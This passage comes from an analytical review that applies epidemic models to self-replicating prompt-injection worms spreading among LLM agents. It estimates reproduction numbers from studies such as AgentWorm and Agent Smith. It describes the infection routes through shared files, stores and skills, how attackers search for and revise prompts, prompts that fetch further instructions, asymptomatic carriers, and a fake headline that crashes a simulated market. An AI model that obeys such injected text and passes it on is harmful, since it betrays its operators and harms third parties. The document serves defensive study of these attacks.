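The last two factors can also change over time. In Niu and colleagues' model of false claims, agents that have received a claim adopt it at one rate and reject it at another, so p_adopt is the adoption rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Agents can also check a claim before they encounter it, which protects them until they lose the correction. If they lose corrections at three times the rate they check claims, three quarters of them are susceptible at any time. An AI agent would similarly become susceptible again if a warning dropped out of its working context.

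### Two meetings or seven?

The paired meetings run by Papadopoulos and colleagues are the best basis for a worked estimate because most of the spreading agents had caught the text from another agent. The 88% with the text in their system prompt infected 55% of their partners and the rest infected 17%, so the average chance of infection per meeting is

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50.

An infected agent therefore needs about two meetings with susceptible agents to replace itself, and more than that for the outbreak to grow. This average applies as long as the 88:12 split stays the same across generations.

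Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that a text will tend to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per meeting. With p = 0.50, this threshold is again 2. Using the 61% measured for the first agent, which the researchers infected themselves, would lower it to 1.6.

The rule assumes that every agent an infected agent meets is as susceptible as the test agents. If only 30% are and the rest are immune, the chance of infection per meeting falls to 0.15, and an infected agent needs about seven meetings to cause one new infection on average. If an infected agent meets one new agent a day and its operator cleans it after a week, R is 3.5 when all the agents it meets are as susceptible as the test agents, but only about 1.06 when 30% are.

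Who meets whom also matters. Suppose 30% of all agents run a susceptible model, but companies tend to use a single model, so 80% of a susceptible agent's contacts are also susceptible. The chance of infection per meeting is then 0.4, and three meetings are enough for the outbreak to grow, although it would mostly stay inside those companies. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a next-generation matrix for populations with several model families. Each entry is the average number of new cases in one family caused by a case in the same family or another, and R is the largest eigenvalue. Filling in the matrix requires infection rates both within and between models.

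### How AgentWorm gets 21 to 32

*AgentWorm* uses its success rates to project how the prompt would spread among 40,000 agents. In each cycle, an infected agent tries to infect k = 5 peers, with a success rate a that ranges from 0.40 for the most resistant model to 0.84 for the most compliant. Operators clean a share c of infected agents per cycle, and cleaned agents can be reinfected.

Infection multiplies the number of infected agents by 1 + ka per cycle while nearly everyone is susceptible, and clean-up multiplies it by 1 − c. The paper converts both into continuous rates and divides one by the other:

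R = ln(1 + ka) / [−ln(1 − c)].

With a clean-up rate c of 5%, R is between 21 and 32. The success rates come from experiments, but the 5% is an assumption representing occasional manual oversight. The paper also considers a clean-up rate of 50%, for which the same formula gives only 1.6 to 2.4. These values match the paper's projection that 37% to 58% of agents would stay infected.

| Share cleaned per cycle | R at a = 0.40 | R at a = 0.84 |
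|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 32 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 1.02 |

Raising the clean-up rate c from 5% to 50% divides every estimate by 13.5. The measured rates matter much less. Counting every agent that passed the text on, whether or not it carried out the harmful task, only moves the range at c = 5% from 21–32 to 26–34. The paper doesn't give the length of a cycle, so we can't easily judge which clean-up rate is realistic.

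*AgentWorm* concludes that more frequent clean-up cannot by itself prevent a large outbreak. By its own formula, however, clean-up would be enough if operators cleaned more than 67% of infected agents per cycle with the most resistant model, or 81% with the most compliant. The formula assumes operators can clean an agent in the same cycle in which it was infected. If every infected agent instead has one full cycle to spread the prompt first, it stays infectious for 1/c cycles on average, where c is the clean-up rate, and R is ka/c. R is then 40 to 84 at a clean-up rate of 5% and 4.0 to 8.4 at 50%. It never falls below 2 however thorough the clean-up, so the paper's conclusion would hold.

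With one peer per cycle, the average success rate of 63%, and half of infections cleaned, the paper's formula gives a reproduction number of 0.70 and the direct count gives 1.26. Only the second is above 1, the level an infection must exceed to persist.

The paper's graphs use the label R₀ for another quantity, ka (the number of infections per cycle), which ranges from 2.0 to 4.2. It equals the reproduction number only if a case lasts exactly one cycle.

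All these figures assume that agents mix equally and meet new peers in every cycle. An agent that kept the same five peers could infect at most five others, not 32. Since every agent has the same number of peers, ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩², and the threshold stays positive however many agents there are. The projection therefore cannot be used to test whether hubs would make the threshold vanish.

### Random pairs in Agent Smith

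Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, also assumed equal mixing. Their agents chat in random pairs, and in each round half of them ask questions and half answer. Only the agent asking can infect its partner. Let ρ be the share of agents carrying the infectious image, β the chance that a carrier asking a question infects a clean partner, and μ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Then

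dρ/dt = βρ(1 − ρ)/2 − μρ.

The first term is halved because an agent asks questions in only half of the rounds. R is β/(2μ), so the infection persists only if β is more than twice μ, and the infected share then settles at 1 − 2μ/β. Otherwise the infection dies out from any starting share. Gu and colleagues propose β ≤ 2μ as a test for defences, which can meet it by lowering β or raising μ.

This threshold is also positive, and it doesn't depend on the number of agents. A larger population only takes longer to infect. If every attempt succeeds and no agent recovers, the equation gives about 14 more rounds for a billion agents than for a million.

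Each agent in these simulations stores a fixed number of recent images, so it loses the infectious one, and recovers, after receiving that many newer ones. An agent asks about as often as it answers, so it can pass the image on about as many times as the number of images it stores. R is therefore at most about 2 when agents store two images and about 10 when they store ten.

At R = 2, the equation predicts that half of the agents stay infected. In the simulations with two stored images, however, more than 90% were infected after about 23 rounds, probably because infected agents kept receiving fresh copies, which restarted their infectious period. The equation leaves this out because it assumes that what an agent receives doesn't affect its chance of recovery. R can therefore be a poor guide to how common an infection becomes, even when it is a fair guide to whether the infection takes off.

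### Counting new infections directly

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring R directly. It simulates personal assistants that have private memories and cannot message one another. A text spreads when one assistant puts it into a file and another user asks their assistant to read that file. In simulations with 30 assistants, each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The number later fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out.

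The reproduction number should be estimated from early cases only. Every case except the first few has exactly one source, so the average number of transmissions per case over a finished outbreak is always below 1, however contagious the text was. The study reports that 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. These figures cover whole outbreaks, in which the average must have been about 0.9. A negative binomial distribution with that mean and a dispersion parameter D of 1 would give 53% and 67% for the same two figures, so the number of transmissions varied much less between assistants than the SARS estimate of D = 0.16 would imply.

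Exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. When a clean assistant read a file, the file was infected 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Assistants that read an infected file adopted its message 69% to 100% of the time. The first rate cannot go straight into the formula for R because it depends on how many files are already infected. Calculating R would require counting how many assistants read each file that an infected assistant writes.

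Files can also outlast the infection of the agent that wrote them. In one run, a single file accounted for 22 of 30 infections over 41 time steps, including infections its readers passed on. Cleaning the agent that wrote it would not have stopped the file from infecting others. In such a setting, n has to include every agent that could read an agent's files for as long as those files stay in circulation.

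The estimated R of 1.3 to 2.1 depends heavily on the experiments' design. A server run by the attacker restored the text to its original wording between assistants, which removed much of the copying error. In smaller simulations without the server, on a different model, the text fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second hop in 30% of runs. The researchers built the 30-assistant networks so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily, which made a moderate R likely from the start. Infections grew linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas an R above 1 should produce exponential growth in a large population.

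### Which way are the estimates biased?

Researchers chose most of these texts because they spread well. Papadopoulos and colleagues selected theirs by testing them on chains of two hops. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a separate search for each model. It took 4,002 test jobs to find a text that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. The resulting estimates apply to an attacker who can afford a similar search, and one with a larger budget might do better. The estimates are too high for a text that somebody writes casually or that arises by accident.

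Idle agents and forced contact probably raise the rates further. If agents read only one in ten messages from strangers, the number of meetings in the worked estimate rises from two to 20. In *AgentWorm*'s projection, up to three attempts on the same target also count as one contact.

Rates from the first hop can also be too high for later hops. The projection applies single-step rates to every generation, even though direct messages became less effective along *AgentWorm*'s own chains.

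Short experiments can bias the results the other way, because they end before some chains do. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended with every agent infected or with the chain recently active. After correcting for this, the paper estimates that a chain has a 98% chance of continuing for another hop with that model and a 71% chance with GPT-5.6 Luna. These percentages are not reproduction numbers, because a chain continues if any of the agents at one hop infects another, which becomes more likely the more agents there are at that hop.

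Sampling error is also large. If 10 of 20 meetings lead to infection, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 30% to 70%, so the number of meetings needed could be between 1.4 and 3.3. The interval is too narrow if the 20 spreading agents all carry copies descended from the same few. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that their error bars are conditional on the previous hop, and that the variation over a whole chain is probably larger.

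Suppose an infected agent meets 1 to 10 others, 10% to 90% of them are susceptible, and the chance of infecting each susceptible one is 0.3 to 0.6. R could then be anything from 0.03 to 5.4. The experiments show that R can exceed 1 under favourable conditions, but they don't show whether it is above or below 1 for agents in ordinary use.

### What would make an estimate defensible?

The most convincing method would be to release a harmless, traceable text in an isolated copy of a real system and count how many other agents each early case turns into new sources. Niu and colleagues counted first-generation cases in this way, but with false claims and only six agents. The count should start with agents that caught the text from others, because agents that read a lot are more likely to catch it. Starting with randomly chosen agents would miss much of the effect of hubs.

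Researchers would also need to know how long infections last in practice. Operators' incident records could show how long it takes to clean agents and remove infected files, as long as the analysis allows for infections that nobody has found yet. To estimate the susceptible share, researchers would have to weight the adoption rate for each pair of models by how often agents running those models read one another's output.

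A reproduction number (R) calculated by multiplying separately measured factors needs checking against an actual outbreak. *EVOMAL* (2026) does something similar for malicious skills written by coding agents, comparing the product of three factors measured in the starting round with the observed growth per round over the next five rounds. A large gap would suggest that a factor is missing or changes as the text spreads. But growth per round equals R only if each case causes all its new infections in the following round.

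The number of cases needed to show that R is above 1 depends on how much cases differ in the number of infections they cause. If R is 1.5 and D is 1, it takes about 60 independent early cases for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 1. If D is 0.16, it takes about 240. Cases from the same outbreak share a text and a network, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. *Share-Borne AI Virus* accounts for this in its chain estimates by resampling whole simulated networks instead of single infections, and an estimate of R would need the same kind of resampling.

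## Where does the comparison with disease break down?

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of the security of agents that trade on financial markets, applies epidemic theory to AI agents with few changes. Wang and Saxena note that computer viruses persist only above a threshold, which falls towards zero on scale-free networks, and they present self-replicating prompts as the next kind of worm. They estimate that R = kp, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader obeys it and passes it on. In published tests, Claude Opus 4.6 followed injected instructions 10.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.6% of the time. At those rates, R would exceed 1 with ten readers per message for Claude and four for Gemini. Wang and Saxena treat the rates as upper limits for p, because an agent can obey a text without passing it on.

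There is a reasonable case for the comparison, because agents have shared channels and persistent memory, both of which expose them to the same text repeatedly. Of the 15 published trading designs in the review, 14 read news and 10 pass free text between agents. In *AgentWorm*, agents carried out the stored prompt's harmful task again after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the prompt had arrived.

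*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* divides an agent epidemic into seeding, contagion and recovery. All three can work differently among agents than among people, which sometimes helps an infection and sometimes hinders it.

### Many agents, one model

Bond percolation treats each link as independent, so one agent accepting a text doesn't change the probability that the next one will. This assumption fails when many agents run the same model, because a text that fools one of them will probably fool the others.

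In the network with nine ordinary nodes for every 22-contact hub, T_c is 1/12. A prompt with T = 0.05 on every link has an R of 0.6, and its outbreaks average 1.5 cases. An attacker might instead write many prompts, of which one in ten exploits a weakness that all the agents share and has T = 0.5, while the rest never work. The average T is still 0.05, but a prompt that works has an R of 6, and the percolation equations give an epidemic that reaches about 63% of nodes.

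So averaging T over prompts before calculating R is a mistake. Most prompts do worse than the average, but the attacker needs only one that does much better. If the attacker writes 20 prompts and each independently has a one in ten chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88%.

Differences between agents do not have this effect. If every prompt had T = 0.5 for a random tenth of the agents and failed on the rest, every prompt would have R = 0.6.

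When agents share a model, a prompt written to exploit that model spreads more easily because the average of p is higher. Wang and Saxena argue that sharing a model helps by removing variation in p from one hop to the next, but only the average matters in their formula. If a prompt works 30% of the time on one model family and never on any other, it needs four readers per message to keep spreading when every agent uses that family, but 17 when only a fifth of them do.

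Of the 15 trading designs, 12 use the GPT-4 family. Switching some agents to another company's model may help less than it seems. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors in handling malicious instructions may be less closely correlated than these errors on test questions.

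Giving agents different instructions may also be only a partial remedy. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured how preferences for certain styles of reasoning spread among three agents running one model. An index of their mutual influence was 1.50 when all three had the same neutral instructions and 1.30 when their instructions differed. This is weak evidence, since the study used only three agents, which exchanged preferences rather than malicious prompts. The index is also above 1 whenever the agents influence one another at all, so it can't show whether an epidemic threshold has been crossed.

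### Fixes and cures

Correlated susceptibility can also help defenders. A vaccination campaign has to reach people one by one, but a company that runs a model for thousands of customers can change it for all of them at once. If the change cut T from 0.5 to 0.05, R in the example would fall from 6 to 0.6, and the outbreak would shrink. The standard models leave out such changes because they keep T constant throughout an outbreak.

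The benefit depends on how many agents the company can reach. If it makes a random 60% of agents immune and the prompt works equally well on the rest, R falls only to 2.4. More than five sixths of agents would have to become immune to bring R below 1. Agents that run downloaded open-weight models would not receive the change unless their operators installed it. Guan and colleagues describe a related limit. Their worm runs open-weight models on the machines it takes over, so no company can stop it by refusing service.

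Wang and Saxena doubt that any patch can remove the underlying weakness, because these prompts exploit the same ability to follow instructions that makes an agent useful. They cite tests in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. But defenders can stop a prompt from spreading without making the model immune. In *AgentWorm*, discarding changes to the agent's files was enough. Two of the three routes in that study relied on a fixed web page or skill, so whoever hosted it could have stopped every chain that used those routes by removing it.

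Warned agents can also cure infected ones, as they did in many of the meetings Papadopoulos and colleagues ran. One cured agent left itself a note explaining what had happened and advising it to assume its files could be compromised, so some of the immunity had spread to it too.

In ordinary epidemic models, an immune person only blocks transmission. To include curing, suppose that an infected agent meets c others per day and that a share w of all agents have been warned. Let a be the chance of infecting an unwarned partner, h the chance that a warned partner cures the infected agent, and μ the rate at which operators clean agents. Then

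R = c(1 − w)a / (μ + cwh).

If each agent has one meeting a day, a = 0.5 and infected agents are cleaned up after a week on average, R is 3.5 when no agents have been warned. If warned agents only resist infection, 71% of agents must be warned to bring R down to 1. If they also cure half of the infected agents they meet, warning 36% is enough. This cure rate is an illustration, since Papadopoulos and colleagues don't report one. Hubs would help the defenders, because infected agents meet them often and a warned hub could cure many of them.

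### Text that survives a clean-up

A cleaned agent may pick up the same prompt again from a shared document. Spread therefore follows the SIS model rather than SIR until somebody fixes the weakness that let the prompt in, and SIS has the lower threshold on fixed networks. Cholera is a closer comparison than measles, because its bacteria can survive in water and infect people without direct contact.

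Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a sizeable share of agents are infected, operators would have to reset most of them at once or the text could spread through the network again. Suppose that 100 infected agents share a store and each has a 1% chance per day of writing the prompt into it. An operator cleans the store and 95 of the agents. Together, the remaining five still have about a 30% chance of contaminating the store again within a week, which would expose the 95 cleaned agents. If the operator first fixes the weakness the prompt exploits, the cleaned agents stay immune to that prompt, though a new one that uses a different weakness could still infect them.

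### Drift and dilution

The formulas for R also assume that an infection is equally contagious in every generation. But agents change a text when they retell it. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, this happens mainly because the text merges with the receiving agent's existing instructions and because each agent condenses it in its own words, often into a form that other agents accept more readily.

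If drift makes the text less contagious, an outbreak can end even if R starts well above 1. If R starts at 3 and falls by a fifth each generation, it drops below 1 in the sixth, and the outbreak averages about 140 cases however large the population is.

But drift doesn't always make a text less contagious, as shown by the chains that continued after their original idea was lost. Copies that spread well become more common whether or not they still do what the attacker wanted, so an outbreak could continue after the text has become harmless. Operators who look only for harmful actions would miss what *AgentWorm* calls asymptomatic carriers, agents that pass on a harmful text without carrying out its task.

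Dilution by other posts, which stopped the spread on the imitation forum, is more clearly a barrier. A busier forum contains more unrelated material, so dilution could be worst at the largest hubs, where a prompt should spread most easily according to network theory.

### When one exposure isn't enough

Standard epidemic models assume that a single contact can transmit an infection. Sociologists call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, a person adopts a behaviour only after several exposures, usually from different people.

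Hubs can lose their advantage when infection requires several exposures. Suppose an agent acts on a text only after receiving it from two different agents. An infected hub with 10,000 contacts can't infect any of them on its own, because it provides only one of the two exposures each needs. In a random network, few of those contacts will have another infected contact while the infection is rare.

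Hubs are also harder to infect. If one link in 1,000 leads to an infected agent, a hub with 22 contacts has at least one infected contact about 2% of the time, but two or more only about 0.02% of the time. An epidemic on such a network therefore needs a critical mass of infected agents to start, however high T is. Groups whose members are all connected to one another become more important, because two infected members can both transmit to a third. In simple contagion, the second transmission would often be redundant.

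Very large hubs can regain some of their advantage if two infected sources are enough to infect an agent. A hub that reads 10,000 others has two infected sources on average once one agent in 5,000 is infected, and it can then expose all of its own readers once. But if infection requires a fixed share of an agent's sources to be infected, say 10%, this hub would need 1,000 infected sources and would be very hard to infect.

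Self-replicating prompts may not need repeated exposure to spread. In the paired meetings run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, one infected partner was often enough, which points to simple contagion. Later attempts in *AgentWorm* succeeded less often than the first, so there is no sign that repetition makes a text more persuasive. But all the attempts on a target came from the same agent, so the experiment didn't test whether receiving a text from several agents would be more persuasive.

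Developers could require several exposures. Wang and Saxena recommend that trading agents wait for independent confirmation before they act on important news. Liu found that using three evaluators instead of one reduced their influence on an agent by about 69%, again in a very small experiment. This protection depends on the sources being independent. Wang and Saxena note that many outlets copy the same wire services, so an attacker who controls one hub may appear to have several confirmations.

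### Attackers choose where to start

An attacker can start at a hub instead of a random agent. This makes a large outbreak more likely if R is above 1, but it doesn't change R, so it doesn't move the threshold.

Attackers can also do a lot of damage below the threshold if they can easily infect many agents directly. At R = 0.9, each initial infection leads to an average of ten cases, including itself, so infecting 1,000 well-separated agents would produce about 10,000 infections.

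Inside a company, attackers have less choice. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that only a few of the company's agents may have contact with outsiders, so a text might need to pass through several agents to reach one with valuable permissions. Such a chain can succeed even if R is not above 1. If the only route has three hops and each succeeds half the time, the text reaches its target one time in eight. In many current systems the attacker doesn't need a chain, because compromising one agent gives access to the machine that all the agents share.

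Viruses mutate at random, but an attacker can work out why a prompt failed and change it, so a value of T measured today may be too low for next month's prompt. Revising prompts this way only works well if the attacker can test them under realistic conditions. For example, the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed in a fully connected team did poorly when they had to go through an intermediary. An attacker can also change what infected agents do without infecting them again if the original prompt tells them to fetch further instructions, as one of those in *AgentWorm* does.

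An outbreak doesn't always need an attacker to seed it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* considers agents that start behaving unsafely by accident during ordinary work. If this happened once in a million tasks, a population that completed a million tasks a day would produce about one seed a day. Where the first cases appeared would then depend on where agents work rather than where an attacker wants to start.

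### An epidemic or a broadcast?

An epidemic spreads from one infected agent to another, whereas a broadcast reaches many agents directly from one source. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned store and 5% of them follow the malicious text, 500 agents are infected in a single step. R is still zero if none of them can write anything that other agents read. An epidemic that started from one case with R = 1.5 would take about 13 generations to infect as many.

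R therefore doesn't measure the harm from a broadcast. That harm depends on how many agents read the source, how many of them follow the text, and what those agents can do. Removing the text quickly or restricting who could edit the store might have protected the 500 agents, but lowering R would not have.

Unlike a disease, a false message can cause widespread harm without spreading from one agent to another. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded one stock, basing their decisions on how three real language models had responded to the same kinds of news and prices. With 400 agents, a fake headline caused a crash in every run. No agent passed the headline on, but they all read it and sold their whole positions at almost the same time. When agents using one of the models acted on separate schedules, only 13% of runs with 400 agents ended in a crash.

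Harm can also spread between agents without any of them copying text. In the same simulation, 400 agents running a model that sold when prices fell deepened an existing crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each sale lowered the price that the other agents saw, which led some of them to sell too. Finding and isolating infected agents would not have helped, because no agent was infected. Automatic trading halts and loss limits outside the model prevented both kinds of crash.

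Wang and Saxena apply R = kp to a forum where every agent reads every post. With p at 10.7%, they conclude that such a forum crosses the threshold once it has more than ten agents. But this counts the same readers as new for every copy, although the first post has already reached everyone. If agents that refused the text once refuse it again, which seems likely when they run the same model, later copies will infect hardly anyone.

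Attackers may also find it easier to broadcast a prompt than to have agents copy it to one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to spread a goal on Moltbook could flood the forum with automated posts, since any post can reach any agent. Copying from agent to agent becomes more useful when the targets are in separate networks that no single post can reach, or when the attacker wants the text to survive after the original is removed.
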